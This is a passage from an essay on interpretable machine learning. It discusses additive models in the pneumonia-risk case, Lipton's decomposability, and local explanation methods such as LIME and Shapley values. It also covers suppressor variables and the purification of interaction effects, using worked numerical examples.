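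Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used one of the project's datasets to train an additive model that included pairs of features. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, and has 46 features taken from patients' histories, physical examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352. It has 56 terms, made up of a graph for each feature and heat maps for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Its area under the curve was 0.858, compared with 0.854 without the pairs, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The differences are small, but they show that the readable model performed at least as well as the unreadable ones here. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds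 that the model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks on these data.

To get a prediction, one reads a score off each graph, adds the scores to a baseline, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−total score))

A total of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%, close to the average. The curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, reaches zero at about 70 and rises to +0.35 at 86. If no other feature contributes anything, a patient of 40 has a total of −2.47 and a risk of 7.8%, and a patient of 86 has a total of −1.85 and a risk of 13.6%. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, which would raise the older patient's risk to about 30%.

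The graph for asthma has only two positions, no and yes, and it is lower at yes, so the new model had learned the same mistake as the old one. Caruana and colleagues could repair it by deleting the graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting a graph does not change the general level of the predictions, because they had centred every graph so that its average over the training patients is zero.

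The researchers also found two similar graphs that the original project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the predicted risk. They suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, and they would edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this.

The graph for heart rate looked odd for another reason. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or that somebody had assumed it was normal, and there were no recorded values between 40 and 120. The feature therefore did not measure exactly what its name suggests, so reading the column headings is not a reliable way to check Lipton's requirement on inputs.

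The study convincingly shows that people can find serious mistakes by looking at a model's parts, though it is not a controlled comparison and reports no trial of the repaired model on patients. The usual measure of accuracy could not have revealed the mistake, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training set. Correcting the asthma graph would, if anything, make the model look worse on the test set. To find the mistake, someone had to see the graph and know that asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia.

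### Every part, or a meaningful portion

Murdoch and colleagues use the pneumonia model to illustrate modularity, their weaker standard, which requires only that people can interpret a meaningful portion of the model independently of the rest. They also apply the term to neural networks with a modular architecture or an attention mechanism (a component that assigns weights to different parts of the input), but concede that these features give only limited insight into how a network works.

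The pneumonia case supports Lipton's "each part" more strongly than it supports requiring only a meaningful portion to make sense. Suppose a hospital could read 40 of the 56 graphs, and the one for asthma was among the other 16. The model would still be modular, and the hospital would still send asthmatic patients home. In the 1990s, the researchers could have fixed the mistake they knew about in the neural networks, but the networks weren't used because they might have contained others like it.

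Taken literally, though, Lipton's standard is too strict even for the additive model. Each of its curves is the sum of many small trees, and Caruana and colleagues averaged the results of 100 rounds of training on resampled data. No single number inside those trees means anything to a doctor. The model is decomposable only if we count the finished curves as its parts, and Lipton doesn't say how finely to divide a model. The curves seem a sensible choice, because the trees affect the prediction only through them.

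It is also unclear what an intuitive explanation of a part has to achieve. The requirement makes more sense as a demand to know what each part does than as a demand that each part be medically plausible. The curve for age jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67, through changes in activity or health insurance. They consider whether the jump at 86 arises because doctors treat the very old differently, or is an artefact. A reader can see what the curve does at 86 without knowing why. If decomposability required medical plausibility, the asthma graph would make the model uninterpretable, which would be perverse, since doctors could reject that graph because it was so easy to interpret.

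Lou and colleagues' concept of intelligibility is stricter than decomposability in one respect. They write in their 2012 paper that even linear models lose intelligibility when they have hundreds of terms, whereas Lipton puts no limit on the number of parts. Caruana and colleagues, however, later trained an additive model with more than 4,000 terms and called it surprisingly intelligible. It predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using the records of 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each, and was practically as accurate as boosted trees (0.7833 against 0.7835).

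But they examined the predictions for three patients instead of going through the terms, and they acknowledge that experts can't carefully study so many graphs. At one minute per graph, the 4,456 graphs would take 74 hours. A model whose every part makes sense offers little protection until somebody has looked at the parts. They suggest sorting the graphs by importance, for example by how much accuracy the model loses without each one. That measure could easily put a rare condition near the bottom of the list, however much it matters to the patients who have it. Another of their measures, the largest contribution that a term makes for any patient, would be safer.

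### Whether a simulatable model is always decomposable

On the nested scheme in the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, no model can be simulatable without being decomposable. The linear model of flat prices with the unnamed scores A and B is one counterexample, and a small tree makes another. Suppose a bank decides on loans with three questions about anonymous features:

| Question | If yes | If no |
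|---|---|---|
| Is V7 above 0.31? | Go to the question about V2 | Go to the question about V12 |
| Is V2 above −1.4? | Grant the loan | Refuse |
| Is V12 above 2? | Grant the loan | Refuse |

For an applicant with a V7 of 0.5 and a V2 of −2, the tree outputs a refusal after two comparisons. Anyone can memorise the whole tree in a minute and predict its decision for every possible applicant, so it is simulatable whether judged by its size or by the work per prediction. But nobody outside the bank can explain any of its three comparisons, so the tree is not decomposable.

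The survey's scheme does allow the reverse case, in which a long linear model with plainly named features is decomposable but not simulatable.

The survey makes the levels fit together by making decomposability part of simulatability. It generally defines simulatability as a person's ability to simulate a model or think it through, with complexity as the main obstacle. For decision trees, it also requires that the features' meaning be easy to understand. A tree with anonymous features therefore can't count as simulatable, and the nesting is true by definition. Elsewhere, the survey treats the two conditions separately. It says that a linear model with complicated engineered features is far from decomposable, and that a linear model too large to think about as a whole has doubtful simulatability.

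People can reason about the tree, including V7, to a considerable extent. This counts against one possible defence of the nesting, which is that simulating a model properly means reasoning about it and nobody can reason about V7. People can work out that a higher V7 never helps an applicant whose V2 is below −1.4, and that it can lead the bank to refuse such an applicant if V12 is above 2. But they can't judge whether this is a sensible way to lend money. An auditor could reproduce each of the bank's decisions and never notice a mistake like the one about asthma. Simulating a model and judging whether it makes sense are different abilities, so it is better to have a word for each.

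### Linear models, deep networks and engineered inputs

Lipton argues that, to match a deep neural network that works on raw or lightly processed data, a linear model often needs features that experts have heavily engineered by hand. In his view, choosing between the two therefore often means a trade-off between the linear model's algorithmic transparency and the network's decomposability.

As evidence, Lipton cites one of his own studies, which he presents as a case where linear models can approach the performance of recurrent neural networks only by losing decomposability. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) treated gaps in hospital records as informative, since staff tend to measure what worries them. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward, could learn from a plain series of indicators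 showing whether each value was missing. Linear models couldn't use the raw series nearly as well, but they improved when given features engineered from it.

How much interpretability is lost depends on the features. A nurse would easily understand, for example, the share of hours in which nobody measured a patient's heart rate, but a dozen statistics about the timing and spacing of the gaps would be harder to explain.

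A larger difficulty with the trade-off is that the deep network has the advantage only in its inputs. Its millions of weights have no intuitive explanations, and neither do the intermediate quantities it computes, so by Lipton's own definition the network isn't decomposable either. He has shown that a linear model can lose decomposability through its features, which is a good reason to examine those features before calling the model interpretable, but it doesn't follow that a deep network is decomposable.

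Additive models also make the choice less stark than Lipton's comparison suggests. In the pneumonia project, medical experts had to divide every continuous measurement into ranges before logistic regression could make good use of it. They split age into ten bands, from 18–39 to 89 and over. The additive model could use age in years and learn the shape of the curve, and when Caruana and colleagues gave it the experts' ranges instead, its area under the ROC curve fell by about 0.01. For a table of well-named measurements, a model can therefore use nearly raw inputs and still have parts that people can read. This doesn't extend to images, because a curve showing how the brightness of a single pixel affects a diagnosis would explain nothing, even though everybody knows what brightness is.

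## The case for explaining one prediction at a time

Someone whose bank has refused them a loan usually wants to know why and what they could do differently, rather than to study the bank's model. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, distinguish such questions from those of developers, who may ask whether a system works as intended. Specialists sometimes look at single cases too. Caruana and colleagues, for example, couldn't study all 4,000-odd terms of their hospital model, so they examined its predictions for three patients.

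US law requires lenders to give refused borrowers the "principal reasons" for the decision. These must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). The federal regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty still applies. The requirement discourages discrimination, because lenders have to commit themselves to a reason, and it helps applicants correct errors or improve their position. An applicant can benefit in both ways without understanding the lender's whole model.

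Lipton adds that people can contest a decision only if the explanation makes claims that could be shown to be false, and there is some way to change the decision if they are. "You missed two payments in March" meets the first condition, because the applicant can check it against a bank statement.

### Simple near one input

A model that is complicated overall may behave simply around a single case. Molnar's *Scope of Interpretability* gives the example of a flat of 100 square metres. Price may not rise linearly with size across the whole market, but it may between 90 and 110 square metres.

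Suppose a model predicts a flat's price, in thousands, as 30 times the square root of its size in square metres. For a flat of 100 square metres it predicts 300, and the curve's slope there is 1.5 thousand per square metre. A straight line through that point with the same slope gives 285 for 90 square metres and 315 for 110, both within 0.4 of the model's predictions. For a studio of 25 square metres, the line gives 187.5, while the model predicts 150. The line therefore explains the model's prediction for the first flat well, but not its prediction for the studio.

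Decision trees provide local explanations without any approximation. A full tree of depth 20 has over a million possible predictions, but only 20 answers lead to the one for a particular flat. Those answers fully explain the prediction, and any flat with the same answers gets the same prediction. However, they don't show what the tree would predict if one of them were different, because changing the third answer, for example, leads to a part of the tree that the explanation doesn't cover.

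### Dividing a prediction among the features

A linear model has no path, because every feature affects every prediction. We can instead calculate how much each feature moved a prediction away from the average prediction. Suppose the average flat has 70 square metres and three rooms. The flat model's average prediction is 20 + 210 − 30 = 200 thousand. For a flat of 80 square metres with four rooms, it predicts 20 + 240 − 40 = 220 thousand.

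| Feature | Average flat | This flat | Weight × difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 70 | 80 | 3 × 10 | +30 |
| Rooms | 3 | 4 | −10 × 1 | −10 |
| Prediction | 200 | 220 | | +20 |

The flat costs 20 thousand more than average because its extra size adds 30 thousand and its extra room subtracts 10 thousand. Without the comparison to the average, the contributions would be 240 thousand and −40 thousand. These are correct, but they are measured against a flat with no floor area and no rooms, which is a stranger comparison.

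The contributions always add up. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French survey with an application to insurance, gives the short derivation:

Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]) = (b + Σ wᵢxᵢ) − (b + Σ wᵢE[xᵢ]) = prediction − average prediction

E[xᵢ] is the average value of feature i, and the constant b cancels out.

These contributions are also the model's Shapley values, as Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. To apply it to a prediction, one starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and credits each with the change it causes. If the agent reveals the size first, the prediction goes from 200 to 230, and the number of rooms then brings it down to 220. If the agent reveals the rooms first, it goes from 200 to 190 and then up to 220. Size gets +30 and rooms −10 in both orders.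 In a model with interactions the credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all of them:

φⱼ = Σ [|T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p!] × [v(T and j) − v(T)]

Here p is the number of features, the sum runs over every set T of features that excludes j, and v(T) is the average prediction when only the features in T are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in T come before j. With two features, this fraction is always one half.

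Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating these values. They proved that these values are the only additive way of dividing a prediction that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. For linear models, they also give each contribution as the weight times the feature's difference from its average, but they print the constant b as the starting value. That must be a slip, because 20 + 30 − 10 is 40. The starting value has to be the average prediction, as it is in their diagram.

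The formula for linear models assumes that the features are independent, but size and number of rooms are correlated. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the formula holds only for the "interventional" variant of Shapley values, which doesn't use the known features to infer the unknown ones. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that the alternative, which does, splits credit between correlated features and can even credit a feature that the model doesn't use. For instance, it might credit the number of windows in a flat because flats with many windows tend to be large.

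Interactions cause a more serious difficulty. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons in refusal notices. Shanklin and colleagues test the idea on an invented applicant with four weaknesses. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

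| Weakness | Shapley value | Fall in the score if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries, although correcting either of the other weaknesses would help more. If the lender had recorded the use of credit wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. But ranking the weaknesses by the last column isn't always right either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason. So even with full knowledge of the model, "why was I refused?" can have several defensible answers.

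### Explaining a group

Molnar's two ways of explaining a group of predictions can give different impressions. Take a building with three flats:

| Flat | Size and rooms | Effect of size | Effect of rooms | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 square metres, 3 rooms | −60 | 0 | 140 |
| B | 60 square metres, 4 rooms | −30 | −10 | 160 |
| C | 70 square metres, 5 rooms | 0 | −20 | 180 |
| Average | 60 square metres, 4 rooms | −30 | −10 | 160 |

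The averages show that the building is cheap compared with the market mostly because its flats are small. But they don't explain the price of flat C, which is of average size and cheap only because of its rooms. Listing the flats separately avoids this problem, though it would be tedious for a block of 200.

If the agent treats the building as the whole dataset, the point of comparison changes as well. For flat C, size then contributes +30 and rooms −10, because C is larger than its neighbours and has more rooms. These figures explain why C costs more than the other flats in the building, but they no longer explain why the building is cheap.

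### LIME

Linear models and trees are easy to explain because their workings are visible. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method designed to explain single predictions of any model, including one whose workings are hidden. LIME became the standard example of the local approach.

To explain how a model classified a piece of text, LIME makes many altered copies of it, each with a random selection of words removed, and asks the model to classify every copy. Each copy z gets a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original x:

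π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the weight falls. LIME then chooses a small number of words and fits a linear model g to the original model's outputs f, making this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The explanation is the short list of words with their weights in g. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of removing words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with about 94% accuracy on posts it hadn't seen. For one post, LIME's list included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a coincidence in the dataset that wouldn't hold elsewhere. As with the asthma graph, the problem didn't show in the accuracy figure, but here explaining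 a single prediction was enough to expose it.

The paper describes two limits of the method. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. An explanation made of image patches also cannot show that a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned.

### How well local approximations fit

Recent tests suggest that these methods often describe a model's behaviour around a case better than at the case itself. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a small neural network on artificial data with two features and chose 50 points where it was almost undecided between two classes. He fitted a simple model to 3,000 random samples around each point and tested it on 4,500 others. The average squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 across the whole neighbourhood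 but 0.109 close to the point, about twice as large. Only 4.3% of the test samples were that close, so they had little effect on the overall average. This was a hard test because predictions change quickly where a network is undecided, and Burger did not weight samples by closeness, as LIME does.

Burger then used LIME's fitting procedure to explain a random forest's predictions for 250 people in census records. He compared LIME's usual random samples with samples of real people similar to each person. The most important feature differed in 90% of cases, and the explanations from LIME's usual samples fitted the forest less well. Drawing a second sample of similar people changed the most important feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling the features among those people changed it in 16–20%, with almost no effect on the fit. So two explanations can fit the model about equally well and still give different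 main reasons for the same prediction.

The faithfulness of an explanation also depends on the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored explanations for faithfulness on a scale where random ones get about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on Californian house prices, but they scored 0.29 and 0.31 on ratings of wine quality.

There is also no agreed measure of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure keeps only the features in the explanation and checks whether the prediction stays the same, while another removes those features and checks whether the prediction changes. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has either a bankruptcy or no income, and an applicant has both. An explanation that lists only the bankruptcy passes the first check and fails the second. Shanklin and colleagues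 conclude that an evaluator has to decide what the explanation means and justify that choice by how the explanation will be used.

### Objections to local explanations

Lipton warns that a saliency map of an image's most influential pixels may change completely when a single pixel moves. The flat model shows how this can happen. Add a tiny ripple to it:

price = 20 + 3 × size − 10 × rooms + 0.01 × sin(1000 × size)

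The ripple never changes a price by more than 0.01 thousand, which no buyer would notice. But the slope for size now varies between −7 and +13 thousand per square metre, so an explanation based on the slope at exactly 80 square metres could give any value in that range.

Looking at a wider range partly solves this problem. Between 75 and 85 square metres, the price still rises by almost exactly 3 thousand per square metre. Fitting a line to a neighbourhood, as LIME does, smooths out such ripples. But the neighbourhood has to be much wider than the ripples and much narrower than the real bends in the function, and for an unfamiliar model nobody knows the right width in advance.

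Mittelstadt and colleagues' main complaint is that most available methods produce, at best, "locally reliable but globally misleading explanations". They compare the methods to Newtonian physics, which engineers can use safely because they know where it stops being accurate. A refused applicant who receives a list of weights doesn't know where those weights stop applying. Stating the range would help, as in "1.5 thousand per square metre, for flats of 90 to 110 square metres", but Mittelstadt and colleagues found in 2019 that researchers generally avoided testing where their approximations held.

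They prefer contrastive explanations, which give an alternative case with a different result. For example, the model would value the 80-square-metre flat at 230 thousand instead of 220 thousand if it had three rooms instead of four. The model calculates both figures, so no approximation is needed. They acknowledge that the person may not care about the alternative given.

Rudin objects that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still misrepresent how it makes them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the available data. A second model could imitate it fairly well by using race, and so explain that someone is predicted to be arrested "because they are black", although the original model never uses race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it included race in a linear model of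 COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

This is a strong argument against imitations, whether they cover the whole model or one neighbourhood. But it doesn't count against every local explanation, and neither does her point that a perfect imitation would make the original model unnecessary. The path through a tree is perfectly faithful but only a small part of the tree. The same is true of the contributions of +30 and −10 in the flat model.

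### What one explanation reveals about other cases

People usually want to apply an explanation beyond the case it came from. For example, an applicant who learns that late payments counted against them will expect prompt payment to help next time. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine when such conclusions are safe and give the most general assessment of the local approach so far.

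The definition starts from what the recipient already knows about the model, for example that it is a decision tree. Many trees are compatible with the prediction the recipient has seen, and fewer are compatible with both the prediction and the explanation. The explanation is informative if, on some finite sample of other cases, it rules out a pattern of predictions that the first prediction alone had left open, and uninformative otherwise.

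Shapley values are uninformative in this sense for trees of unlimited depth. This holds even for additive models whose curves are such trees, where Shapley values accurately give the height of each curve. If a curve may jump anywhere, it could have any height at 81 square metres, whatever its height at 80. Shapley values become informative once the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth. Slopes are also uninformative if the function may have ripples like those above, but they become informative if there is a known limit on how fast the slope can change.

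A contrastive explanation generally has the same weakness, since a model without known limits on its behavior could treat every case near the alternative differently from the alternative itself. The explanation is informative if the alternative is the closest case to the original with a different result, because then every closer case must get the original result. The search methods used in practice don't guarantee finding the closest case.

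Some explanations remain informative for trees of any depth, such as a rule that describes a region of cases and guarantees the same prediction for all of them. A path through a tree is such a rule, which is a good reason to prefer it to an approximation when the model is a tree.

Günther and colleagues still consider other local explanations helpful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm, as in the newsgroup example. They are more concerned about legal and safety-critical decisions. They recommend supplementing explanations with information about the model's complexity or stability, so someone asking about one decision also needs to know something about the whole model.

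### Two meanings of "global"

Ribeiro and colleagues hoped to build up a picture of the model from local explanations by choosing a few representative predictions and showing them together. Günther and colleagues prove that, for models of unlimited complexity, any finite number of uninformative explanations is still uninformative when taken together. Their standard is strict, since an explanation counts as informative only if it lets the recipient rule something out with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could make some conclusions highly probable.

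People often call such collections, and averages over them, global explanations. "Global" here has the dataset-level meaning used in Murdoch and colleagues' *Interpretable Machine Learning*. It does not mean that a person can grasp the whole model, as Lipton's simulatability requires.

The average effect of a feature can differ greatly from its effect on individual predictions. Suppose a model adds 10 thousand for an extra room in flats above 70 square metres and subtracts 10 thousand in smaller ones, and half the flats in the data are of each kind. The average effect of an extra room is zero, so a chart of average effects would show no effect, although the number of rooms matters for every flat. Explaining a single prediction would reveal more about the role of rooms than this global chart does. Separate charts for the two halves of the data would show both effects, but somebody would first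 have to know to divide the flats at 70 square metres.

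## Can one part be understood apart from the others?

The case for reading a model part by part assumes that a weight or a curve has a meaning of its own. Lipton warned against accepting this blindly. The weights of a linear model may seem intuitive, but they depend on which features the model includes and how those features were prepared. In his example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

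Some invented figures show how this can happen. Vaccination here halves everyone's risk of catching flu, but most vaccinated people are old, and old people start with a higher risk.

| | Vaccinated | Of these, caught flu | Not vaccinated | Of these, caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old people | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Everyone else | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

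A linear model with vaccination as its only feature gives it a weight of +1.2 percentage points, as if the vaccine caused flu. Adding a second feature for old age changes the weight on vaccination to −6 points, halfway between the vaccine's effect on old people (−10 points) and its effect on everyone else (−2 points).

### How a weight changes sign

The flat model's weight of −10 on rooms is just as fragile. Suppose that flats have 25 more square metres for each additional room, on average:

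size = −5 + 25 × rooms + remainder

The remainder is the difference between a flat's size and the typical size for its number of rooms, and it averages zero for any number of rooms. If an estate agent loses the column for size and has to retrain the model on rooms alone, we can work out the result by substituting this expression into the old formula:

20 + 3 × (−5 + 25 × rooms + remainder) − 10 × rooms = 5 + 65 × rooms + 3 × remainder

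The new model has no feature for the remainder, so least squares gives 5 + 65 × rooms. The weight on rooms changes from −10 to −10 + 3 × 25 = +65. In general, leaving out a feature changes each remaining weight by the missing feature's weight times how much the missing feature tends to rise for each unit increase in that weight's feature.

Both weights are correct. The −10 is the difference in value that goes with an extra room among flats of the same size. The +65 is the difference among flats as they come on the market, where an extra room usually means a bigger flat. Both models predict a value of 200 thousand for the average flat, which has 70 square metres and three rooms.

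The preparation of the features can reverse the sign too, even if no information is lost. An agent might replace size with "spare area", meaning the floor area beyond 25 square metres per room. The original formula then becomes

price = 20 + 3 × (spare area) + 65 × rooms

For the flat of 80 square metres with three rooms, the spare area is 5 and the price is 20 + 15 + 195 = 230 thousand, as before. Every other flat also keeps its old price. An extra room lowers the price if the size stays the same and raises it if the spare area stays the same, so the weight on rooms means little unless the reader knows whether the other column contains size or spare area.

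### Holding the other features fixed

Molnar writes in *Scope of Interpretability* that interpreting a single weight always assumes that the other features stay at the same value, which he says is not the case in many real applications.

Sometimes the footnote describes a possible change, such as putting up a wall to turn a three-room flat of 80 square metres into a four-room flat of the same size. But nobody sells an 80-square-metre flat with 20 rooms, for which the model would predict a value of 60 thousand. And some features can't vary separately even in principle. A model of patients examined on one day might use both age and year of birth, but no patient could be ten years older and have the same year of birth, so the weight on age describes a comparison between a possible patient and an impossible one.

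Explanations of single predictions have the same problem. The interventional variant of Shapley values changes some features without regard to the others. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) report the objection that this means evaluating the model on "impossible data points". According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues nevertheless recommend this variant for almost all uses, because the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues took the opposite position for risk management, arguing that the interventional variant can give implausibly large contributions to highly correlated features.

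### Features that carry weight without being informative

A feature can have a large weight even if it has no relation to the outcome at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example from brain recordings. One channel picks up the brain signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel picks up only the heartbeat:

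x₁ = signal + heartbeat

x₂ = heartbeat

The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, although x₂ contains no information about the signal. Features like x₂ are called suppressor variables because they suppress noise in another feature.

The feature that looks useless can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the task is to tell two experimental conditions apart. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second has almost none (0.04). The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

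Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best weights for problems of this kind, in which only x₁ is informative and both features contain noise:

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two features, and c is the correlation between the two noises. In the classifier above, c is about −0.77 and s₁ is about 2.6 times s₂, which gives the ratio of 2. The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated. Otherwise the best possible linear classifier uses the suppressor, so more data or better training won't eliminate its weight.

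A medical example comes from Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. To put invented numbers on this, let normal pressure be 100 + 0.5 × age, and let the risk depend on how far a patient is above normal:

risk score = pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

A 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 135 and an 80-year-old with a blood pressure of 155 are both 15 above normal for their age, so the model gives them the same score. Age has a negative weight because the model uses it only to work out what is normal, and without that term it would overestimate the risk of old patients. A doctor might misread the negative weight as meaning that older people are safer.

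The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination. A hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex may be using a relation between sex and job performance in the data. Or it may be removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature, which makes its output less dependent on sex. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out that an auditor can't tell which from the weight alone.

Many methods for explaining predictions also assign importance to suppressors. Wilming and colleagues calculated the results of a range of popular methods on their two-feature problem, and most of them gave the suppressor some importance. The tests that researchers use to check explanations have the same weakness, because removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse.

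For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2013 to replace the weights with an "activation pattern", which depends on how each feature varies together with the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, output)

In the heartbeat example, the output is the signal itself. The heartbeat varies independently of the signal, so the second channel gets zero, as one would want. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to additive models, whose curves can also represent suppressors. In slides about this work, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) sort the features of a model that uses hospital records to predict deaths. Some features are uninformative but have a sloping curve. Others are somewhat informative, but the model uses them in the opposite direction. Still others predict death on their own, but the model does not use them.

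An activation pattern helps identify which features are related to the outcome, but it doesn't describe the model's parts. It can't be used to calculate a prediction, and dropping the second channel because its entry in the pattern is zero would return the heartbeat to the prediction.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. This conclusion is too broad, because the formula x₁ − x₂ is easy to interpret for someone who knows what the two channels record. The examples show instead that a large weight should not be taken as evidence that the feature is related to the outcome. It is also unclear how often suppressors get large weights in practice. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues say that suppressors are widespread in real data, but they give examples rather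 than a count.

### One function, several sets of parts

In models with interactions, even the division into parts is a matter of choice. Take a model that adds 40 thousand to the price of a flat if it is on the top floor and the building has a lift, and nothing otherwise. With x₁ = 1 for the top floor, x₂ = 1 for a lift, and 0 in the other cases, the term is 40·x₁·x₂. For any two numbers,

x₁·x₂ = 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ − 0.25 + (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5)

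so the model could equally well contain 20·x₁ + 20·x₂ − 10, plus a joint term of 40(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5).

| Top floor | Lift | 40·x₁·x₂ | 20·x₁ + 20·x₂ − 10 | New joint term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Yes | No | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| No | Yes | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Yes | Yes | 40 | +30 | +10 |

In each row, the last two columns add up to the third. In the first version, a lift is worth nothing by itself, and its graph is a horizontal line. In the second, a lift is worth 20 thousand by itself, and a further adjustment favours flats with both features or neither. Both versions give the same total for each flat, and one can produce any number of others that do so by shifting amounts between the joint term and the single-feature terms.

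Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) use the same identity in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* to show that "and" and "or" contain the same interaction, but with opposite signs. To isolate this interaction, they propose the convention that every row and column of the joint term's table must average zero. Their algorithm moves any nonzero average out of the table and into the single-feature effects.

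The lift example takes a few steps if all four kinds of flat are equally common. The joint term starts with 40 for a top-floor flat with a lift and 0 elsewhere. The row for top-floor flats averages 20, so 20 moves to the effect of the top floor, which leaves −20 without a lift and +20 with one. The column for flats without a lift now averages −10 and the column for those with one averages +10, so these amounts move to the effect of the lift. This leaves +10 for flats with both features or neither and −10 for the rest, as in the table above. Finally, the averages of the single-feature effects move into the constant. With less regular data the algorithm has to go over the rows and columns repeatedly, but Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges.

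The result depends on how common each kind of flat is. If 10% of flats are on the top floor and 90% have a lift, independently of each other, the convention gives

40·x₁·x₂ = 36·x₁ + 4·x₂ − 3.6 + 40(x₁ − 0.1)(x₂ − 0.9)

Now the top floor is worth 36 thousand and the lift 4 thousand. The 36 thousand is a sensible figure, since it is the average premium for a top-floor flat when nine in ten flats have a lift. But it describes the population of flats as well as the model. In a town where only 10% of flats have a lift, the top floor would be worth 4 thousand under the same model, with the same predictions.

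Lengerich and colleagues think the true distribution of the data is the correct one to use, but admit that it is seldom known. They tried several estimates of it. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, changed noticeably with the estimate, while in one type of model the curve for age hardly changed.

Their results also show that joint terms can mislead without a convention. In a model of Californian house prices, the joint term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed the peaks in the ocean and made it clear that they had come from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. The risk is smaller for models that fit the single-feature curves first and add pairs afterwards, as Lou and Caruana's method does, because less then needs moving. Lengerich and colleagues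 still found some single-feature effects hidden in the pairs of such models.

### Curves that can replace one another

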